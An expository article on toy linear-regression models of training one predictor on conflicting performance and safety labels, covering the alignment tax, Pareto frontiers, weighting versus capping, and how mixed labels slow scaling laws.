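# Toy models of training one predictor on two conflicting objectives, such as performance and safety

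## What is being traded off, and what is a toy model of it?

Toy models of conflicting objectives are small mathematical models, most of them linear regressions, in which one predictor learns from examples that serve two different targets. Developers want a language model to be useful to the person asking and to avoid causing harm, but on some requests these aims call for different answers. Researchers study this conflict in toy models because they can calculate in advance how a change in the training data will affect a regression's predictions. Nobody can do this for the behaviour of a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

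### One request, two answers

*Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on training language models under a safety constraint, gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response is a full, well-organized answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer should rank higher if the two are judged only on helpfulness, and the refusal should rank higher if they are judged only on harmlessness. Both rankings are correct by their own criteria, but the model has to return a single response.

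In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and expected the best behaviour to involve a compromise between the three. For example, an assistant asked for help with building a bomb should politely refuse. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI faced the same conflict in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They put helpfulness first during training, but asked their labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that the tension persists in recent reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

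### Labels, loss and the ridge penalty

Training on labelled examples means giving a predictor inputs paired with the outputs wanted for them (the labels) and adjusting it until its outputs are close to the labels. Suppose the input is the number of rooms in a flat and the label is the monthly rent in hundreds of euros. Linear regression fits a rule of the form rent = b × rooms, with one coefficient per input if there are several. The loss measures how far the rule's outputs are from the labels, usually as the average squared error. If the examples are a one-room flat with a rent of 3 and a two-room flat with a rent of 5, the loss is lowest at b = 2.6, where it equals 0.1.

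The rule fits the training data well, but a developer cares about the test loss, which is the average loss on inputs not used in training. Suppose the true rate is 2 per room and both landlords happened to charge 1 too much. A three-room flat should then cost 6, but the fitted rule predicts 7.8, a squared error of 3.24.

The ridge penalty guards against this by adding λb² to the average squared error that the regression minimises, which discourages large coefficients. At λ = 0.5, the coefficient drops to about 2.17. The loss on the two training flats rises to 0.57, but the prediction for the three-room flat moves to 6.5 and its squared error falls to 0.25. At λ = 5, the penalty shrinks the coefficient too far, and the predicted rent for the same flat is 2.6, which is worse than the prediction with no penalty.

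### Two targets for one predictor

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the central model of this kind to study how much data a new company needs to compete with an established developer that faces stricter scrutiny over safety. Each company labels part of its data for performance and the rest for safety, then fits one ridge regression to all of it. The paper derives how the performance loss depends on the amount of data, the mix of labels and the ridge penalty.

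In the model an input x is a list of numbers that stands for a user's query. The performance target β1 is a list of coefficients, one per number in x; multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, written ⟨β1, x⟩, gives the best output for performance. The safety target β2 does the same for safety. A predictor with coefficients β then has two test losses, the performance loss L1 and the safety loss L2:

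L1(β) = E[(⟨β1, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²]

L2(β) = E[(⟨β2, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²]

Here E stands for the average over all inputs the predictor might meet. The developer starts with N unlabelled inputs, picks a fraction α of them at random, labels those with the performance target, and labels the remainder with the safety target. This α is the mixing fraction. The regression then chooses the β that minimises

(1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − ⟨β, Xᵢ⟩)² + λ‖β‖²

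where Xᵢ is the i-th input, Yᵢ its label and ‖β‖² the sum of the squared coefficients. Nothing in an input reveals which target produced its label, so this is a pooled fit: one rule has to serve all the labels together. The labels contain no careless landlords, since every one of them is exactly right for its own target. But for a predictor judged on performance, an example labelled for safety acts much like an overcharged rent, and Jagadeesan and colleagues point out the resemblance to noisy data. That is why the ridge penalty matters in a model without any random error.

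Suppose, for example, that each input consists of two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the performance target be β1 = (2, 0) and the safety target be β2 = (0, 2), with the output loosely representing how forthcoming the answer is. For the input (1, 1), a harmless query, both targets give 2, so there is no trade-off. Most of what people ask an assistant is presumably of this sort. For the input (1, −1), a contested query, the performance target gives 2 and the safety target gives −2. A predictor with coefficients (1, 1) returns 2 for the harmless query, matching both targets, and 0 for the contested one, missing each target by 2. Half of all inputs are contested, and each of these has a squared error of 4 against either target, so both losses are 2.

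The size of the conflict, L*, is the expected squared difference between the outputs of the two targets. In the example, the squared difference is 0 on half the inputs and 16 on the other half, so L* = 8. The correlation ρ measures how closely the targets agree, from 0 when they are unrelated, as in the example, to 1 when they are identical. Under the assumptions of Jagadeesan and colleagues, L* is proportional to 1 − ρ.

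### Good compromises and wasteful ones

Only some ways of giving up performance improve safety. The table lists five predictors for the two-coefficient example, all fitted with unlimited data.

| Predictor | Labels and penalty | Coefficients | Performance loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all for performance, λ = 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 8 |
| B | three quarters for performance, λ = 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
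| C | half for performance, λ = 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| D | all for performance, λ = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| E | half for performance, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Nobody should choose D, because B has both a lower performance loss and a lower safety loss. B is said to dominate D, and C dominates E in the same way. D and E are worse because of their ridge penalty of 1, which halved every coefficient and was unnecessary with this much data. Among A, B and C, the losses alone don't determine which is best, because switching from one to another lowers one loss and raises the other.

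The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable loss pairs where neither loss can fall without the other rising. With unlimited data, a short formula gives the entire curve. A, B and C lie on the frontier, but D and E do not. A developer at D or E can therefore improve the model without deciding how much safety is worth, while a developer at B has to trade one objective for the other.

Developers commonly pick in one of three ways. The first is to give each loss a weight and minimise the sum. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for models that score answers. They multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 and added it to the helpfulness loss. With equal weights, C has the lowest total in the table, at 4. The second way is to cap one loss and minimise the other. If a regulator will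 tolerate a safety loss of at most 5, B is the best of the five pairs. The third way is to leave the loss unchanged and choose the mix of labels. Bai and colleagues also did this, varying their data from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 per cent while keeping the total at about 42,000 comparisons. The companies in *Safety vs. Performance* combine the last two methods. Each has a cap on its safety loss and chooses its mixing fraction (and its ridge penalty) to get the best performance the cap allows.

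### The alignment tax

Performance lost in this way is commonly called the alignment tax. The idea reached the literature on language models mainly through two 2022 papers, one by Ouyang and one by Bai, although Askell and colleagues had already used the term in December 2021. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) credits all three papers.

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. The trained model followed users' instructions better but did worse on several standard tests, which covered reading comprehension, choosing the sensible ending to a story, and translation from French. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing updates on the original training text into the new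 training, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests. They worried that if the better-behaved model is also less capable, people have a reason to use the other one.

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found that whether alignment training helped or hurt performance depended on model size. Their small models performed much worse after training, a drop they called a severe alignment tax, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on most of the tests than before, an alignment "bonus". They acknowledge that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured the large models. They still warn that conclusions from small models alone could be wrong for large ones, and that warning probably applies to a two-coefficient regression too.

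Those results concern ability on standard tests. The same paper also reports a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer may have to give up some helpfulness to get a safer model even if test scores don't fall. The toy model can represent either tradeoff, depending on what the performance target stands for, and Jagadeesan and colleagues cite both as motivation.

The term has since broadened. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety discussion, includes extra developer time and computing power in the tax as well as lost performance. Measured in computing power, the tax was very small for Ouyang and colleagues, whose largest run took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the term to the changes in a model's other values when training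 strengthens one of them. In the toy models, the tax is only the rise in performance loss that comes with a lower safety loss. Moving from A to C in the table, for example, cuts the safety loss from 8 to 2 and raises the performance loss by 2, so the tax is 2.

### Why a regression can stand in for a language model

Linear regression is used as a toy model of a language model partly because the loss of both can fall in the same way as training data grows, even though a language model does not simply compute a weighted sum of its inputs. As the number of training examples N grows, a language model's loss has been observed to fall roughly as a power law, N to the power −ν, where ν is the scaling exponent. Linear regression with very many coefficients does the same under suitable assumptions about the inputs and the target. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 as an empirical estimate for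 language models. At that rate, ten times the data cuts the loss to about 46 per cent of its original value, and a hundred times the data cuts it to about 21 per cent.

The other reason is that the mathematics is tractable. A regression's test loss depends on which examples are in the training set, but this variation largely averages out when there are many examples and coefficients. Random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, then gives a formula for the loss in terms of N, α, λ and the statistics of the inputs. With this formula, one can calculate how the loss changes when the data double or when a company relabels a tenth of its examples, without training anything. But the formula is exact only in the limit of very large N, and Jagadeesan and colleagues derive their scaling laws from it without bounding the remaining error. They also state the laws only up to constant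 factors, so the laws give rates of improvement and the points where those rates change, but not the absolute size of the loss.

A toy model can show that a conflict between two targets is enough, by itself, to produce some effect, and whether that effect grows or shrinks as data become plentiful or the targets become more alike. This is useful because many other causes act at once in a real language model. The toy model cannot show that the conflict exists, because the correlation ρ is an assumption, so it cannot refute the view that larger systems will learn to be helpful and harmless together. It also doesn't estimate the size of the tax for any actual system.

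Squared error also fixes how bad a compromise is, in a way that does not always suit the subject. In the example above, the output 0 on a contested query lies halfway between a full answer and a refusal, and its error against either target is a quarter of the error of the opposite extreme. But half of the instructions for making a bomb may not be a quarter as bad as all of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that some safety objectives do not fit a linear rule, such as a requirement that a model work well for several groups of people. If a single predictor can satisfy every group, a company with unlimited data can meet the requirement without losing users, so there is no trade-off.

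The evidence that regressions can stand in for language models is also limited. The power-law match between the two is for training on a single objective. In the slides for *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt list the comparison for two objectives as future work.

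## What does the trade-off look like with unlimited data?

The model is easiest to solve when the developer has unlimited data, because it no longer matters which examples happened to end up in the training set. The average squared error over the training examples becomes the expected squared error over all possible inputs. At a mixing fraction of α, a regression without a ridge penalty therefore minimises

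αL1(β) + (1 − α)L2(β)

### Solving for the pooled fit

To find the minimum, it helps to write the losses with the covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ], a table of how much each input number varies and how the numbers vary together. For any list of coefficients v, the expected value of ⟨v, x⟩² is vᵀΣv. This gives

L1(β) = (β − β1)ᵀΣ(β − β1)

L2(β) = (β − β2)ᵀΣ(β − β2)

L* = (β1 − β2)ᵀΣ(β1 − β2)

In the earlier two-number example, Σ is the identity matrix and vᵀΣv is the sum of the squared entries of v, so L* = 4 + 4 = 8, as before.

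At the minimum the derivative with respect to β is zero:

2αΣ(β − β1) + 2(1 − α)Σ(β − β2) = 0

Collecting terms gives Σ(β − αβ1 − (1 − α)β2) = 0, and therefore

β = αβ1 + (1 − α)β2

(The last step requires Σ to be invertible. If it isn't, several lists of coefficients solve the equation, but they all produce the same outputs.)

The pooled fit is an average of the two targets, weighted by the share of labels that come from each, because the mean of a set of labels has the smallest average squared distance to them. On the contested query, the performance label is 2 and the safety label is −2. If three quarters of the labels are for performance, their mean is 1, and predictor B returns exactly 1.

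The losses follow by subtraction. The pooled fit differs from the performance target by (1 − α)(β2 − β1) and from the safety target by α(β1 − β2). Putting these into the formulas for the losses gives the result that Jagadeesan and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

L1 = (1 − α)²L*

L2 = α²L*

For B, with α = 0.75 and L* = 8, the losses are 0.5 and 4.5, as in the earlier table. The pooled fit's training loss is α(1 − α)L*, which is 1.5 for B. More data can't reduce this loss because the labels contradict each other.

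### The frontier

Taking square roots and adding removes α:

√L1 + √L2 = √L*

This is the formula for the Pareto frontier. Every pooled fit without a penalty satisfies it, and no predictor can do better, because the square root of an expected squared difference behaves like a distance. Going from one target to the other through a third predictor is never shorter than going directly, so √L1 + √L2 is never less than √L*. For predictor D from the earlier table, √L1 + √L2 = √1 + √5 ≈ 3.24, while √L* = √8 ≈ 2.83. D's sum is larger because its ridge penalty pulled its coefficients away from the straight line between the two targets.

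The argument doesn't depend on the predictor being linear. A neural network of any size has the same limit, as long as both losses are averages over the same inputs and the two targets disagree on those inputs.

The curve predates its use in AI safety. Toure, Auger and colleagues (2018), in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems*, proved that any two quadratic losses have a frontier of this form, up to the scale of each loss, if their matrices of second derivatives are proportional. The central model meets this condition because both matrices are 2Σ. Glasmachers (2018), in *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems*, traces what is probably the earliest test problem of this type to Schaffer, who used two one-dimensional squared distances.

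### The first step is cheap

The table gives the losses for L* = 1. For any other size of conflict, multiply both losses by L*.

| Mixing fraction α | Performance loss | Safety loss | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

If a developer starts with only performance labels (α = 1) and switches a tenth of them to safety labels, the safety loss falls from 1 to 0.81 and the performance loss rises by only 0.01. Switching the next tenth lowers the safety loss by another 0.17 and raises the performance loss by 0.03. Switching the fifth tenth, from α = 0.6 to α = 0.5, lowers the safety loss by 0.11 and raises the performance loss by 0.09. Past the halfway point, each switch raises the performance loss by more than it lowers the safety loss. The last switch, from α = 0.1 to α = 0, removes the remaining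 0.01 of safety loss and adds 0.19 to the performance loss.

The exchange rate in the last column is the performance loss that a developer accepts for each unit of safety loss removed, for a very small change in α. When α rises, L1 changes at the rate −2(1 − α)L* and L2 at the rate 2αL*. Dividing one by the other gives

−dL1/dL2 = (1 − α)/α

L* cancels out of the exchange rate, so at a given mix the rate is the same whether the conflict is severe or mild. But the same change in the mix produces a larger move along the frontier when the conflict is severe.

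The performance loss L1 is flat at its minimum, β1, while the safety loss L2 is steep there, so a small first step toward β2 improves safety with almost no loss of performance. This holds even when the two losses have different covariance matrices, as they may if a developer measures performance on one population of queries and safety on another. The best compromises may then follow a curve between β1 and β2 instead of a straight line, but Toure and colleagues show that the frontier still starts with an exchange rate of zero at the performance end. They prove the same for a wider class of smooth, strictly convex losses (losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), under mild conditions on how the losses change near the two ends.

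### Mixing, weighting and capping

With unlimited data, mixing the labels, weighting the losses and capping the safety loss all lead to the same set of predictors.

A developer who minimises w1L1 + w2L2 gets the same predictor as one who sets the mixing fraction to α = w1/(w1 + w2), because dividing the weighted loss by w1 + w2 doesn't move its minimum. The exchange rate at that minimum is w2/w1, so a small further reduction in L2 would raise L1 by w2/w1 times as much. The largest weight that Bai and colleagues tried, 10 on harmlessness, corresponds to α = 1/11 in the toy model, which gives a safety loss of about 0.008L* and a performance loss of about 0.83L*.

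Now suppose that a regulator caps the safety loss at τ. Since √L1 is at least √L* − √L2, and √L2 can be at most √τ, the best performance loss available is

L1 = (√L* − √τ)²

The developer reaches it by labelling a fraction α = √(τ/L*) of the data for performance. If τ is at least L*, the cap has no effect and α = 1. With the earlier cap of 5 and L* = 8, α is about 0.79 and the performance loss is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for B.

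Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this mix, with no ridge penalty, is optimal for a company with unlimited data. They restrict the cap to at least L*/4, so that companies always label at least half of their data for performance. The paper's proof sketch of Theorem 1 omits the square from the performance loss, but the theorem and the full proof include it. With L* = 1 and τ = 0.49, leaving it out would turn a loss of 0.09 into 0.3.

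The match between weights and caps is an instance of a general result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, set out the conditions: if the losses are convex, the solution under a cap also minimises a weighted sum, as long as the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, which is the exchange rate at the cap. In the toy model, the right weight on the safety loss (with a weight of 1 on performance) is

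c = √(L*/τ) − 1

For L* = 1 and τ = 0.49, c is about 0.43. The losses of large neural networks aren't convex, so a weighted sum of the two losses can miss some good compromises, whatever the weights.

Even in the convex case, the choice among the three methods matters when the developer misjudges the size of the conflict. Suppose a developer expects L* = 1 and wants a safety loss of 0.49, but L* is actually 1.5. If the developer fixes α at 0.7, or c at 0.43, the safety loss is about 0.74, well over the intended level. Enforcing the cap keeps the safety loss at 0.49, but α falls to about 0.57 and the performance loss rises to about 0.28.

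Ramirez and colleagues argue for caps partly because a weight sets a trade-off, and the developer learns only afterwards what level of safety it produced. In their example, a neural network had to shed half its parameters, and searching for the right weight took seven full training runs. In the toy model, one training run at any α above zero is enough, because it reveals L*, which equals L2/α², and the formula then gives the right mix.

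They also worry that if a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe responses, but enforces this with a weight, the model will give a few in return for slightly more helpfulness. The same problem appears in the toy model. As τ approaches zero, the weight c grows without limit, so no finite weight brings the safety loss all the way to zero. To reach zero, the developer would have to drop the performance labels entirely.

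### Where the size of the conflict comes from

So far L* has been a given number. Jagadeesan and colleagues derive it from assumptions about the inputs and the targets. They describe the inputs by their principal directions, which are combinations of the input numbers that vary independently of one another in the sense of having no correlation. The directions are in order of importance, and the i-th has variance

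i^−(1+γ)

where γ > 0. A larger γ means that the inputs vary mostly along a few directions. The targets are random, and the coefficient of each target along direction i has an expected square of i^−δ, where δ > 0. A larger δ means that the targets depend less on the minor directions. The expected product of the two targets' coefficients along direction i is ρ times i^−δ, which is how the correlation ρ enters the model.

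The expected squared difference between the two coefficients is then

i^−δ + i^−δ − 2ρi^−δ = 2(1 − ρ)i^−δ

Multiplying by the variance of the direction and adding up all directions gives

L* = 2(1 − ρ) Σᵢ i^−(1+γ+δ)

where Σᵢ means a sum over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum is finite because the exponent is greater than 1. It also has a simple interpretation, as the expected square of the performance target's own output. When ρ = 0.5, the conflict is therefore as large as that expected square, and when ρ = 0 it is twice as large.

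If γ = δ = 0.5, for example, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, and L* is about 3.29 for unrelated targets, 1.64 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.33 for ρ = 0.9. The first direction alone accounts for 61 per cent of the conflict. The scaling exponent of 0.34 for language models implies slower decay. In this model it corresponds to γ + δ = 0.34, which raises the sum to about 3.54 and spreads the conflict over more directions. The first direction then contributes 28 per cent and the first ten together about 63 per cent. If that carried over to real systems, fixing a few prominent disagreements between performance and safety would leave much of the conflict in place.

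At a fixed mix, both losses are proportional to 1 − ρ. Under a cap, closer agreement reduces the performance loss much more. Suppose the sum is 1 and the cap is 0.49. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces L* from 1 to 0.6 and the performance loss from 0.09 to about 0.006. At ρ = 0.755, L* equals the cap and the performance loss is zero.

### How much depends on squared loss?

The cheap first step depends heavily on squaring the errors. Take a single coefficient b between two targets b1 and b2, and measure each loss by plain distance. Then

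|b − b1| + |b − b2| = |b1 − b2|

The frontier is a straight line, and each unit of safety gained reduces performance by exactly one unit. Toure and colleagues note that the frontier is also straight in any number of dimensions if the losses are unsquared distances. Glasmachers varies the power of the distance and gets a frontier that bends the other way when the loss is the square root of the distance.

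The next table lists the performance loss and then the safety loss of a predictor at αβ1 + (1 − α)β2, with the distance between the targets set to 1.

| Position α | Distance squared | Distance | Square root of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.81 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.32 and 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 and 0.49 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.55 and 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

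The first step in the last column has the worst trade-off of all, since the developer gives up 0.32 in performance to gain 0.05 in safety.

The predictors are the same in every column. Applying an increasing function to a loss never changes which predictors dominate which, so the set of good compromises stays the same and only the exchange rates change. *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe) makes the same point for a single objective, where minimising a distance and minimising its square give the same answer. Capping a loss therefore still selects the same predictor if the cap is transformed in the same way. For example, a cap of 0.49 on the squared distance and a cap of 0.7 on the distance both select α = 0.7.

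Mixing or weighting the labels does not produce a compromise when the regression minimises absolute error. The median of a set of labels, not the mean, has the smallest average absolute distance to them. If 60 per cent of the labels for a contested query are 2 and 40 per cent are −2, the median is 2, and the 40 per cent have no effect. The regression therefore reproduces the performance target exactly for any α above 0.5 and the safety target for any α below 0.5, so using safety labels for a tenth of the data would not improve safety.

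Language models usually train on neither of these losses, but on the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the training text. Suppose that a contested request has only two possible labels, a full answer with frequency α and a refusal with frequency 1 − α. With unlimited data, the model learns to give the full answer with probability α and to refuse otherwise, with nothing in between. If the developer then counts harmful answers given and full answers withheld, the trade-off is again a straight line. For example, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.9 prevents a tenth of the harmful answers and withholds the same number of full answers.

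Squared loss describes the trade-off better when a response can be partly forthcoming and a small departure from the ideal does little damage. For example, an assistant that explains how a class of poisons works but leaves out the doses may be almost as useful to most of the people asking, and much less dangerous. Where the assistant can only answer or refuse, the finding that a first small step away from the ideal does little damage is probably an artefact of squared loss.

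## What does mixing the labels do when data are limited?

With unlimited data, the pooled fit lies exactly on the line between the two targets, and a ridge penalty only makes it worse. With a finite training set, the fit does not lie exactly on that line, and a ridge penalty can improve it. Some kinds of query appear only once or twice, so the fit depends on the few labels those examples happen to have. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how this affects the performance loss and how large the ridge penalty should be.

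### Why the safety labels act like noise

In the earlier example, the contested query has a performance label of 2 and a safety label of −2. With α = 0.9, if the query appears thousands of times in the training set, its average label is 1.6, and a predictor that returns 1.6 has a squared error of 0.16 against the performance target. If the query appears only once, a predictor that reproduces its label has a 90% chance of matching the performance target and a 10% chance of being off by 4. Its expected squared error is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, ten times as large.

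For a query that appears n times, the average label has an expected squared error of

(1 − α)²D² + α(1 − α)D²/n

where D is the gap between the two labels. In the example, this is 0.16 + 1.44/n. The first part is the price of the compromise and doesn't depend on n. The second part is what n measurements with a random error of variance α(1 − α)D² would produce. The random choice of target for each example therefore has the same effect as noise, except that ordinary noise averages out to zero. The safety labels also pull the average towards the safety target, and more data does not remove that pull.

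In a regression with many coefficients, the counterpart of a rare query is a minor principal direction, along which the inputs vary little. The training data contain little information about the right coefficient there, so a few safety labels can change the estimate a lot. A ridge penalty suppresses the minor directions first, which removes much of the noise but also removes any part of the performance target that lies in those directions.

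### A formula in place of a training run

Random matrix theory gives a formula for the loss, called a deterministic equivalent, that depends only on the covariance matrix, the targets, N, α and λ. The ratio of the actual loss to its value under this formula tends to 1 as the number of examples and the number of coefficients grow together.

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) lists earlier derivations for ridge regression, kernel regression and several kinds of simplified neural network. Jagadeesan and colleagues give one in Lemma 6 for ridge regression with labels from two targets.

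The formula depends on an effective penalty κ. A regression works with the covariance of its N training inputs, which differs from the true covariance matrix Σ, particularly in the minor directions. In the formula, this has much the same effect as using the true Σ with a penalty of κ instead of λ. If sᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, κ is the solution of

λ/κ + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) = 1

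and it is never smaller than λ. *The φ Curve* (2025), which deals with regressions on a single target, defines its "effective regularization" in the same way, as the unique solution of an equation of this type.

To write out Lemma 6, let d = β1 − β2 and M = Σ + κI, where I is the identity matrix. Let q be the sum of sᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)² over all directions, divided by N. Each term of that sum is close to 1 for a direction with variance well above κ and close to 0 for a direction well below it, so q is roughly the number of directions that the regression fits, per training example. The deterministic equivalent of the performance loss is

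L1 ≈ (T1 + T2 + T3 + T4 + T5)/(1 − q)

with

T1 = κ² β1ᵀΣM⁻²β1

T2 = (1 − α)² dᵀΣ³M⁻²d

T3 = 2(1 − α)κ β1ᵀΣ²M⁻²d

T4 = −2(1 − α)κq β1ᵀΣM⁻¹d

T5 = (1 − α)q [dᵀΣd − 2(1 − α) dᵀΣ²M⁻¹d]

T1/(1 − q) is the loss the regression would have if every label served performance. T2 is slightly below (1 − α)²L*, the performance loss with unlimited data. T5 is the error from fitting the safety labels too closely, and T3 and T4 are cross terms that never matter much. (The commentary under the lemma describes the overfitting term as growing with κ, but the formula and the later theorems have it shrinking.)

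In one example, the input has 1,000 numbers that vary independently with variance 1, and there are 2,000 training examples. The targets are unrelated, and each has squared coefficients that add up to 4, so L* = 8 as before. The value of α is 0.75, as for predictor B. Without a penalty, κ = 0 and q = 0.5. T1, T3 and T4 are then zero, and T2 and T5 are both 0.5. This gives a performance loss of (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 2, compared with 0.5 when data are unlimited.

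The additional 1.5 equals α(1 − α)L*, the part of the training loss that more data could not reduce. This is no accident. When κ is small, Lemma 6 simplifies to

L1 ≈ (1 − α)²L* + α(1 − α)L* × q/(1 − q)

which is the formula for a query that appears n times, with L* in place of D² and q/(1 − q) in place of 1/n.

Adding a ridge penalty of λ = 0.15 raises the effective penalty κ to 0.25, lowers q to 0.32, and reduces the performance loss from 2 to about 1.55. The safety loss, which comes from the same formula with the targets swapped, drops from 6 to about 4.75. The penalty made predictors D and E in the first table worse on both losses, but with only two examples per coefficient, a moderate penalty reduces both.

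### Three sources of error

The example gives every direction the same variance, as do earlier papers on mixed labels by Jain and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. Jagadeesan and colleagues allow the variances to differ and choose the best penalty for each N. They use the power laws from the previous section, with variance i^−(1+γ) and expected squared coefficients i^−δ along direction i, and assume infinitely many directions.

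Under these assumptions, κ is of the order of λ or N^−(1+γ), whichever is larger. A shortage of data therefore acts as a penalty even when λ = 0. The regression fits the directions with variance above κ and mostly ignores the others, so the number of directions it fits is about

k = min(λ^(−1/(1+γ)), N)

Theorem 7 then gives the performance loss for any mixing fraction of at least a half. Written with k, it is

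L1 = Θ(k^−ν + (1 − α)²(1 − ρ) + (1 − α)(1 − ρ)k/N)

where ν = min(2(1 + γ), γ + δ). The symbol Θ means that the loss lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. The constants can depend on γ and δ but not on N, α, ρ or λ. The loss here is the deterministic equivalent, averaged over the random targets.

The first term, k^−ν, is the finite-data error, which comes mostly from the directions that the regression leaves out. The part of the performance target's output beyond direction k has size about k^−(γ+δ), which explains the exponent γ + δ. The cap of 2(1 + γ) applies only when the targets depend very little on minor directions. The main error is then the slight shrinkage of the major directions by the penalty, which falls no faster than κ². *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) describes a related weakness of ridge regression on a single target. Its rate is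 the best possible only up to a certain concentration of the target in the major directions. The cap has no effect at the exponents estimated for language models.

The second term is the mixture error, which equals, up to a constant, the performance loss with unlimited data. Changing the penalty or adding data does not remove it.

The third term, the overfitting error, is the variance of the contradictory labels multiplied by the number of fitted directions per example. (The constants absorb the factor α, which lies between 0.5 and 1.) If the regression fits as many directions as it has examples, this error is 1/(1 − α) times as large as the mixture error, the same tenfold difference as for the query that appears only once.

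The next table gives the three errors for a million examples, with all constants set to 1, α = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and ν = 0.34.

| Directions fitted, k | Finite-data error | Mixture error | Overfitting error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.049 |
| 280,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.064 |

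The last row, the regression without a ridge penalty, has the smallest finite-data error, but its total is about twice that of the row above it.

### Balancing the errors

Lowering the penalty raises k, which reduces the finite-data error and increases the overfitting error. Their sum is smallest, up to a constant, where the two are equal:

k^−ν = (1 − α)(1 − ρ)k/N

Solving for k gives

k = [N/((1 − α)(1 − ρ))]^(1/(ν+1))

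and the ridge penalty that produces this k is λ = k^−(1+γ). Both errors are then equal to

[N/((1 − α)(1 − ρ))]^(−ν/(ν+1))

For the million examples in the table, k is about 280,000 and both errors are about 0.014. If γ = 0.17, the corresponding penalty is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. This is more than four times N^−(1+γ), the level below which a penalty has almost no effect.

The balance fails when N is small because the formula gives more directions than there are examples. The finite-data error is then the largest of the three, whatever the penalty. The balance also fails when N is large. The finite-data and overfitting errors are then both below the mixture error, so reducing them further barely changes the total. This gives Corollary 8, which Jagadeesan and colleagues also present in a shorter form as Theorem 2. In the table, c stands for (1 − α)(1 − ρ).

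| Amount of data | Range of N | Ridge penalty | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to c^(−1/ν) | N^−(1+γ) or less | N^−ν |
| Intermediate | from there to (1 − α)^(−(2+ν)/ν) (1 − ρ)^(−1/ν) | (c/N)^((1+γ)/(ν+1)) | (N/c)^(−ν/(ν+1)) |
| Large | above that | ((1 − α)N)^−(1+γ) | (1 − α)²(1 − ρ) |

The scaling exponent therefore falls from ν to ν/(ν + 1) and then to 0 as the dataset grows. If all labels were for the performance objective, the exponent would stay at ν, even without a ridge penalty.

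The penalty causes the slower rate in the intermediate range. If k were kept equal to N, the finite-data error would keep falling as N^−ν, but the overfitting error would not fall. To reduce both, the developer has to let k grow more slowly than N. Each direction then gets more examples, but the regression reaches the minor directions later than it otherwise would.

### An example with a language-model exponent

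Jagadeesan and colleagues take their illustrative ν = 0.34 from a 2022 paper on language-model training by Hoffmann and colleagues. With α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, c is 0.05. The intermediate range begins at

0.05^(−1/0.34) ≈ 6,700 examples

and ends at

0.1^(−2.34/0.34) × 0.5^(−1/0.34) ≈ 59 million examples

The loss falls as a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.34 below 6,700 examples and about 0.25 above that. After the slowdown, ten times as much data cuts the loss to 56 per cent of its previous value, instead of 46 per cent. Beyond 59 million examples, the loss stays near (1 − α)²(1 − ρ) = 0.005.

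The following table compares this mix with a dataset of only performance labels. The last column is for a penalty that shrinks at least as fast as N^−(1+γ). All figures omit constant factors and include only the largest of the errors.

| Examples | Performance labels only | Mix, best penalty | Mix, penalty too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
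| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 0.0091 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 0.0042 | 0.0078 | 0.05 |
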